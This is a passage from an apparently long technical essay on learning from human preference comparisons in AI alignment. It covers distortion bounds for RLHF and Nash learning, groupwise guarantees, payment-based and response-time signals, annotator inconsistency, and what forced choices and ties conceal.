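In a second population, everyone values $y$ above $y'$ by 0.069. Since $\sigma(0.069)$ is also 0.517, the comparisons look the same, but now $y$ has the higher welfare. If each person answers only once, no method can tell the two populations apart, however many people take part. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves more generally that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the ranking by average reward if people of different types choose with probabilities that vary continuously with reward.

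A pairwise calibrated ensemble doesn't distinguish the two populations either. In both cases the members that prefer $y$ have a total weight of 0.517, although 70% of people value $y$ more in the first population and everyone does in the second. Asking each person the same question twice would reveal the difference, if their errors are independent each time. In the first population 37% would choose $y$ both times, compared with 27% in the second.

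### How much welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the policy a method learns. A distortion of 2 means the method achieves only half the possible welfare for some population. In the paper's model, each person values every response between 0 and 1, and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$, where $u$ is the value to that person and $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more.

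They prove that when each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. RLHF without a drift penalty selects the Borda winner, which has a proven upper bound equal to the square of this expression. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* proves an upper bound of twice the expression for the Copeland rule, which majority labels produce.

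| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Borda, at most | Copeland, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The loss is greatest when people choose most reliably, because only their errors show how strongly they feel. Borda's true distortion may be lower than its upper bound, but for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning.

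The lower bound comes from populations in which every comparison is a tie. With $\eta = 5$, suppose 20% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost exactly cancel, so people choose a about half the time against any other response, even though a has a welfare of 0.2 and the others have 0.08 each. A method given only tied comparisons cannot identify a among many responses.

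Nash learning limits the loss of welfare because its policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy, including the one with the highest welfare. Gölz and colleagues turn this win rate into a limit on the welfare gap by bounding the sigmoid above and below with straight lines. Their limit doesn't depend on the number of responses, whereas in the older theory of distortion, where people never make errors, the limit has to grow with that number. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, avoid this growth by assuming that rewards are linear in a response's features, and their bounds depend only on the number of features.

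### What changes under the drift penalty

Nash learning keeps the same guarantee when a penalty holds the policy near the starting model, as long as the policy is compared only with others that stay at least as close to that model. RLHF can do much worse, which Gölz and colleagues prove using training data that contain many responses the starting model rarely writes.

For example, suppose $\eta = 5$ and there are three responses. Of the population, 97% value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while 3% value b at 1 and the others at 0. People choose a over b 71% of the time. But if c is 150 times as common in the data as a or b, nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c. Response b wins 3.6% of those and a wins 3.2%, so RLHF gives b the higher reward. If the starting model almost never produces c, training can do little except move probability from a to b, even though b has a welfare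 of 0.03 and a has 0.194.

The ratio grows exponentially with $\eta$. At $\eta = 10$, a population built in the same way gives a ratio of about 500, but c must be more than 20,000 times as common as a or b. Real preference datasets often contain responses from many systems, so some mismatch with the starting model is normal, though probably not on this scale. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since re-examined the exponential result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards, and their subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

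### Extending the guarantee to groups

A policy can have low distortion for a whole population and still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list that designers fix in advance. A service with user accounts can give different users different policies, but one person may belong to several groups. Ten groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, so training a separate policy for each would leave too little data per policy.

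The algorithm keeps one policy per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the policy and weight of every group that the respondent belongs to. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, is at most the Nash learning bound. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

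The algorithm was tested on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The learner saw one simulated comparison per person. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
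| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The coffee result is more relevant because the ratings came from people, and there the algorithm barely did better than choosing at random. Some of the groups were also chosen because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that treats groups differently. Such a method may gain less from demographic groups in general, because demographics only weakly predicted individual judgments in the studies described earlier.

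### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Strength of preference matters even when there is only one person to please, because training makes tradeoffs between prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Rankings of responses within each prompt provably cannot settle tradeoffs between prompts. Suppose one model answers a medical question better and another writes a better poem. Two developers agree on this, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other cares more about the poem. Their rankings are identical, so any training method that uses only rankings must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the model that is worse for them.

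The Bradley-Terry formula is meant to infer how strongly people prefer a response from how often they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost always reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake, just as they would one with dangerous medical advice, so the formula gives about the same value to fixing either problem. This is also a serious objection to the distortion bounds, which assume that the size of a preference determines how often people make errors.

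Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, out of a fixed budget for all prompts. No money changed hands. The labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments, and said that each took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. After dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, the researchers could fit a reward model by minimising

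$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

where $w_i$ is the payment for moving from $y_i$ to $y_i'$. In their experiments they used a version of DPO with the same kind of loss.

In the most direct test, labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on payments selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. Labellers may have decided which model they preferred by adding up their payments, which would make this test easier. In a simulation, training on exact preference strengths produced 50% more reward than DPO, but human payments are much noisier. Full training on real payments gave mixed results.

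| Measure on held-out data | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Payments shifted the model's emphasis from style to substance, as intended. They did not noticeably improve its accuracy on comparisons, which was still close to chance for both models.

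### Learning the average reward

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so it doesn't determine how to combine different people's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an argument for averaging people's rewards. As shown earlier, adding a constant that choices cannot reveal to one group's rewards can change which option wins when options are ranked by the worst-off group's reward or by Nash welfare, but not when they are ranked by average reward. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. It uses equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

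Anonymous comparisons don't reveal this average, but linked comparisons allow a better approximation. Let $\Delta$ be how much a person values $y$ above $y'$, and $\bar\Delta$ its average over people. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

DPO in effect uses only the first term. In the opening example, $\bar\Delta$ is −0.5 and the variance is 5.25. The first term alone predicts that $y$ wins 38% of comparisons, and adding the second raises this to 53%, close to the true 51.7%. The correction therefore lets a model fit the observed share without scoring $y$ as better on average. The variance estimate comes from a model trained on pairs of answers from the same person.

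With an answer from every type of person on each pair, training can recover the average exactly by keeping only unanimous votes. If $\Delta_u$ is the gap for type $u$, the formula gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y)}{P(\text{all choose } y')} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

so unanimous votes favour the response with the higher average reward. The cost can be enormous. A panel of ten people with the preferences in the opening example would agree on $y'$ 148 times as often as on $y$, but it would agree on anything only about once in 10,000 votes. The researchers also prove that with more than three types, every loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the average must discard all the votes with any disagreement.

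In a test with three simulated types of people, who liked long, short or medium-length text, training on unanimous votes raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and a policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulation redrew the three votes on each pair until they agreed, so these gains don't account for the data lost when split votes are discarded. The researchers suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the rewards, which uses all the data. This is a strong practical argument for ensembles whose members represent known types and have rewards on a common scale.

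### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they feel more strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate average reward from one anonymous choice per person. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up as a random walk until it reaches $b$, for the first response, or $-b$, for the second. The walk drifts at a rate $v$ equal to the first response's value minus the second's. If we ignore the time taken, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the person picks the first response with probability $\sigma(2bv)$.

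The two populations described at the start of this section can be told apart by their response times. In the model, a decision takes $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$ on average. In the mixed population, people who choose $y'$ take about 29% less time than people who choose $y$, because most of them feel strongly. In the uniform population, both choices take equally long.

Echenique and colleagues derive a function $w_b(t)$ of the response time $t$ that makes the estimate

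$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,w_b(t_i)$$

correct on average for any mixture of people, where $z_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the choice. They estimate $b$ from how common very fast answers are. With unlimited data and rewards that are linear in known features, distortion falls to 1.

One experiment tested whether response times improve estimates of a group's average preferences, using 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The target was the average of preference vectors fitted separately to each participant's choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate based on response times pointed about 3.6 degrees away from the target, and the one based on choices alone about 6.5 degrees away. Response times reduced the error, but the error from choices alone was already small, and the task had only two features.

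Response times are harder to interpret for language-model responses, since reading a long answer can take far longer than deciding whether it is good. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) avoids some of these problems by comparing response times only within one annotator or another uniform set of comparisons. It trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the rewards of two responses when the annotator chose between them faster than in other comparisons in the set. On synthetic data, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the comparisons. Its language-model test used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so it doesn't show that timing works for text. Because the method compares speeds only within a set, it gives up information about whether one annotator feels more strongly than another. Standard preference datasets do not record response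 times, but collecting them would take almost no extra effort.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn a distribution of strengths from ordinary comparisons alone. It reports an improvement of 11.2 points over DPO on the small model Pythia-2.8B. But the strengths are always positive, so the method assumes that people agree on which response is better and differ only in how strongly they prefer it. In the opening example it would favour $y$, as Bradley-Terry does.

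### Fixing the scale in advance

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, by Ge and colleagues, proves that the response with the highest welfare can be recovered from one comparison per person. This is consistent with the impossibility results because the theorem gives every preference vector a length of one. With a single feature, this makes every preference equally strong. If people in the opening example always chose the response they valued more, the method would calculate $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ in favour of $y$, although the real average is 0.5 in favour of $y'$. The theorem's guarantee applies only to welfare measured on this fixed scale.

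With many features, equal lengths fix only a person's overall intensity, so someone can still care more about one question than another. Equal lengths would not be enough without the theorem's other assumption, that researchers can ask about any combination of features. Suppose there are 101 responses, each with its own feature. The 20% value only a, at 1, and the 80% value each of the other 100 responses at 0.1. Everyone's vector has length one, because $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, but comparisons between these responses still come out as ties when $\eta = 5$. Researchers would need questions that combine the features of many responses to find out that a is best.

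### Can strengths be compared between people?

An old objection to all these methods is that people's choices cannot put their feelings on a common scale. In the opening example, the second group chooses $y'$ 98% of the time. Its members may care four times as much as the first group, or they may care equally and choose four times as carefully. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the product of how strongly people feel and how carefully they choose, so it cannot separate the two. Response times help a little, since careful people take longer, but Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone is equally careful. An expert may also decide quickly because the subject is familiar, without caring more about the answer.

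Echenique and colleagues reply that refusing to compare how strongly different people feel has serious drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that average reward can be used as a standard once some comparison between people is allowed. These results show why comparing strength of feeling would be useful, but not whether any particular measurement of it is valid.

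Counting votes doesn't avoid comparing how strongly different people feel, because it gives a mild preference the same weight as an intense one. Pairwise calibration also weights them equally. Someone who believes that these strengths can't be compared has no more reason to treat them all as equal than to use any other scale.

Designers can also choose a scale because they consider it fair, without claiming that it measures feelings. Ge and colleagues' unit vectors give everyone the same overall intensity, as does dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation. If the 30% in the opening example feel four times as strongly about every prompt, either rule removes their advantage and $y$ wins, but if they feel that strongly about only a few prompts, they keep much of their advantage. Equalizing overall intensity seems a reasonable compromise for everyday requests, but it is unfair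 to people who have more at stake on every prompt, such as patients who depend on a medical chatbot. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* treats the choice as a social and policy question, and accepts that policymakers might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Rough comparisons of how much people stand to lose are easier to defend than exact ones. Most people would agree that a wrong dose of medicine harms a patient more than a clumsy sentence annoys a reader, and designers can act on that without knowing how much more. When two groups hold opposed moral convictions, people usually disagree about whose loss is greater, and a measurement showing that the smaller group feels four times as strongly would be weak grounds for overruling the larger one.

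## What does a forced choice between two answers hide?

When annotators split evenly between two responses, half the population may prefer each one. People may also be indifferent, torn between two considerations or guessing, and pick a response only because the form requires it. A perfectly calibrated ensemble looks the same in all these cases. It splits its weight evenly between members that prefer one response and members that prefer the other, leaving none for a member that scores them equally. So even if nobody has a preference, the ensemble represents the population as two groups with opposite preferences.

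Uneven splits can also mislead, as random mistakes did in an earlier example. If 20% of people prefer $y$ to $y'$ and the rest choose at random, a calibrated ensemble gives a total weight of 0.4 to members that score $y'$ higher, although nobody prefers $y'$.

### Three quantities behind one percentage

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* works out exactly how much a preference share leaves open. In its model, a person's true answer to a comparison is 1 for the first response, −1 for the second, or 0, which covers ties, refusals and indecision. Let $m$ be the average answer a person would give if asked many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

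$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = P(\text{answer is } 0)$$

The overall lean is $\mu$, the persistent disagreement between people is $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of answers that favour neither response. When the form forces a choice, the model replaces each 0 with a fair coin flip, so the first response's share is $(1+\mu)/2$. The researchers prove that anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ and nothing else. Every combination that satisfies

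$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

fits the data equally well. For an even split, $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ anything from 0 to $1-\alpha$.

Designers can measure $\tau$ by asking the same person the same question twice. Two different people disagree more often than one person changes their answer, and the gap between these rates is exactly $\tau/2$. Designers can measure $\alpha$ directly by offering an option to abstain. The table shows why they need both.

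| What produces the even split | Same answer when asked twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone's view changes from moment to moment | 50% | 0% |
| Half in opposed camps, half without a preference | 75% | 50% |

These cases call for different treatment. An ensemble suits opposed camps, and designers can average out momentary changes of mind. If people have no preference, the system can give either answer. If they can't decide because the prompt is ambiguous, it should ask what the user means.

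Diagnosing individual pairs takes a lot of data. The researchers' simulations used 512 forced answers per question, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an option to abstain, far more than real datasets contain. Estimating an average over a whole dataset takes much less. A thousand repeated comparisons, spread over many pairs, would be enough to estimate the rate at which people contradict themselves, accurate to about three percentage points.

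### How stable are people's answers?

Some near-even splits do reflect lasting disagreement. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated some questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout to make the repeats harder to notice. One question divided the answers 52.9% to 47.1%, yet participants gave their more frequent answer 86.4% of the time on average. Random answers would have averaged about 60% rather than 50%, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance.

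The average and spread of these scores imply that two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for answers from different people. That puts $\tau$ at about 0.6, out of a maximum of 1, so most of the division was persistent. Participants also took longer when they gave the answer they chose less often, and their answers were less stable when their other choices suggested they valued the two patients about equally.

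Judgments of chatbot responses may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past queries and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. The sample is small, and in some of the other 24 cases people may have switched to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice. Still, the result suggests that an ensemble trained on slight preferences learns partly from answers that people would not repeat.

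In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in existing ratings. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to annotators having no real opinion and 14 to annotators forming one on the spot. Because they chose these cases for their inconsistency, the figures can't be used to estimate how common such answers are.

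A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often annotators are inconsistent. When an annotator rated the harm of two prompts that meant the same thing, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistency biases the results, since inconsistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average. But a person who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so the filter may favour people with extreme views over people who make fine distinctions. Using the filter to clean data for an ensemble could remove a real minority.

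*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators keep track of their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their decisions, but on some trials the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the text they had turned down. This is good evidence that explanations can't confirm a preference, but weaker evidence that the choices themselves are unreliable, because nobody repeated a comparison and the explanation page did not show the two responses side by side.

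### Disagreement that is not about values

Even when annotators disagree consistently, they may not have different values. One person may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". They would keep disagreeing if asked the same questions again, although clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why annotators disagreed in two of the datasets later used to test calibrated ensembles. Annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more likely causes for each disagreement.

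| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements concern style. Proportional representation makes sense when annotators disagree about length or format, though a user could just state a preference. It makes less sense when they disagree about errors, because one annotator may have missed a mistake that another caught.

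Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than noise, but their method can't establish this. Two annotators who chose between a long and a short response by flipping coins would often disagree, and a reader would probably attribute the disagreement to the difference in length. Asking each annotator the same question more than once could have helped separate taste from noise.

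Their reward models, built on an older Llama model, also failed to detect divisive pairs. A model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores gave an average reward gap between the two answers of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a preference and 1.22 when they disagreed. Even when most annotators saw a tie, the gap was 0.86.

### What undecided people do when they must choose

The theory above assumes that undecided people choose at random. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 15 questions about kidney patients. One group had to choose a patient, while another could also answer "flip a coin" and did so in 275 of 930 answers.

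| Treatment of undecided answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin flips allowed, then discarded | 89% |
| Coin flips allowed, then counted as half a vote each | 77% |

The forced-choice result matches neither way of counting the coin flips. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the undecided answers must have gone to the more popular patient when people had to choose. In an extreme case, the only difference between two patients was that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. People forced to choose overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less, but most preferred a coin flip when it was offered. Forced choices can therefore make people who are nearly indifferent look like a large majority for one side, and a calibrated ensemble would reproduce that majority.

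Repeating the question would not reveal this error, because someone who settles every close call by counting drinks gives the same answer each time. The model would classify this tie-breaking habit as a persistent preference unless the person had the option to abstain.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who have several priorities that may conflict. They add up the weighted evidence for each option separately, giving $s^+$ for the first and $s^-$ for the second. A person is indifferent if the total $s^+ + s^-$ is below a threshold. If the total is above it, the person is torn when

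$$|s^+ - s^-| < \lambda\,(s^+ + s^-)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how clear the balance must be. A choice between running over a plastic bag or an old sandwich leaves most people indifferent. A choice between saving their mother or 1,000 strangers may leave them torn. A single reward can give both choices a gap near zero, which hides the difference.

In simulations with five priorities, Flanigan and Si varied the way indecisive people answered when forced to choose. They used a learning algorithm based on the assumption that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how much value the learned rule lost, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst decisions.

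| How indecisive people choose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| By which patient is more like them | 2.6% | 39% |

For ordinary decisions the damage is small. The worst cases are much more serious, and they matter most where a system makes high-stakes decisions.

### Fewer questions when people can say they are undecided

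Letting people report indecision also speeds up learning. Flanigan and Si measured the total error in the five learned weights, which can be at most 2. With moderate indecision, an algorithm that used these reports reduced the error to below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. With forced choices that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the error after 100 questions was 0.16. Discarding the undecided answers left an error of 0.34.

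Reports of being torn help because they show that the two sides nearly balance, while a choice shows only which side has more weight. Distinguishing "torn" from "indifferent" made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so one extra button for "undecided" might be enough. But when people were undecided about nearly everything, forced choices worked better in the simulation, partly because they still followed the ideal formula.

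These gains are probably close to a best case. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some random noise, and the algorithm chose each question to be as informative as possible. Preference datasets usually contain fixed pairs, and real annotators may answer "undecided" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge.

### Can ties be trusted?

People use ties differently. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore about how large a difference has to be before one answer counts as better.

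The meaning of a draw is also uncertain. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined votes between pairs of AI models and found that draws depended more on how difficult or subjective the question was than on whether the models were equally good. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3%. These results are a good reason not to treat a draw as proof of equal quality, or automatically as half a vote for each side. But if draws identify difficult or subjective questions, ensemble designers need that information.

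The objection about effort also applies to forced choices, since a tired annotator can click at random. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that random choices on tied pairs distort the strength of preference that a reward model learns. Its theoretical set-up also suggests a compromise in which people can first report a tie, then say which response they would pick if they had to. Developers would still get every forced choice and would know which ones to trust less. Repeating a small sample of questions would show whether people use the tie option consistently.

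### Priorities that single comparisons cannot express

An option to abstain does not help when a preference concerns a whole set of decisions. Suppose a system must give each of two equal goods to person a or person b, and an annotator wants them to get one each. The annotator can't say who should receive the first good without knowing who gets the second. If a gets the second, b should get the first, and vice versa, so the reasons for choosing either person cancel exactly.

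Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons about one decision at a time give no information about the weight of such a priority. Suppose the annotator puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on helping a relative. Only the wish to help the relative affects the answers, so the learned rule gives both goods to the relative. By the annotator's own standards, that rule scores 0.1, while giving each person one good scores 0.95.

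Forced choices can mislead when an annotator wants goods divided proportionally. If the annotator wants A to receive 55% of the goods and B 45%, giving two goods to B is slightly worse than giving both to A. Each comparison therefore favours A, and a standard algorithm learns to give A everything. Equal treatment poses a similar problem, because whether one applicant is treated fairly depends on how a comparable applicant is treated elsewhere.

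The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every possible set of other decisions, but real annotators may have a particular set in mind. Someone who thinks a chatbot already favours one political party might choose a response that favours the other, to restore the balance. That choice contains information, but an ordinary reward model would count it as support for the second party.

The same limit affects people who want proportional representation itself. An annotator may want a chatbot to present a minority view in a fair share of its answers, but can't express that wish by choosing between two answers to one prompt. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities directly and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. For priorities that cancel out completely, developers would also need to ask about several decisions at once, for example by offering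 a choice between two sets of ten answers.
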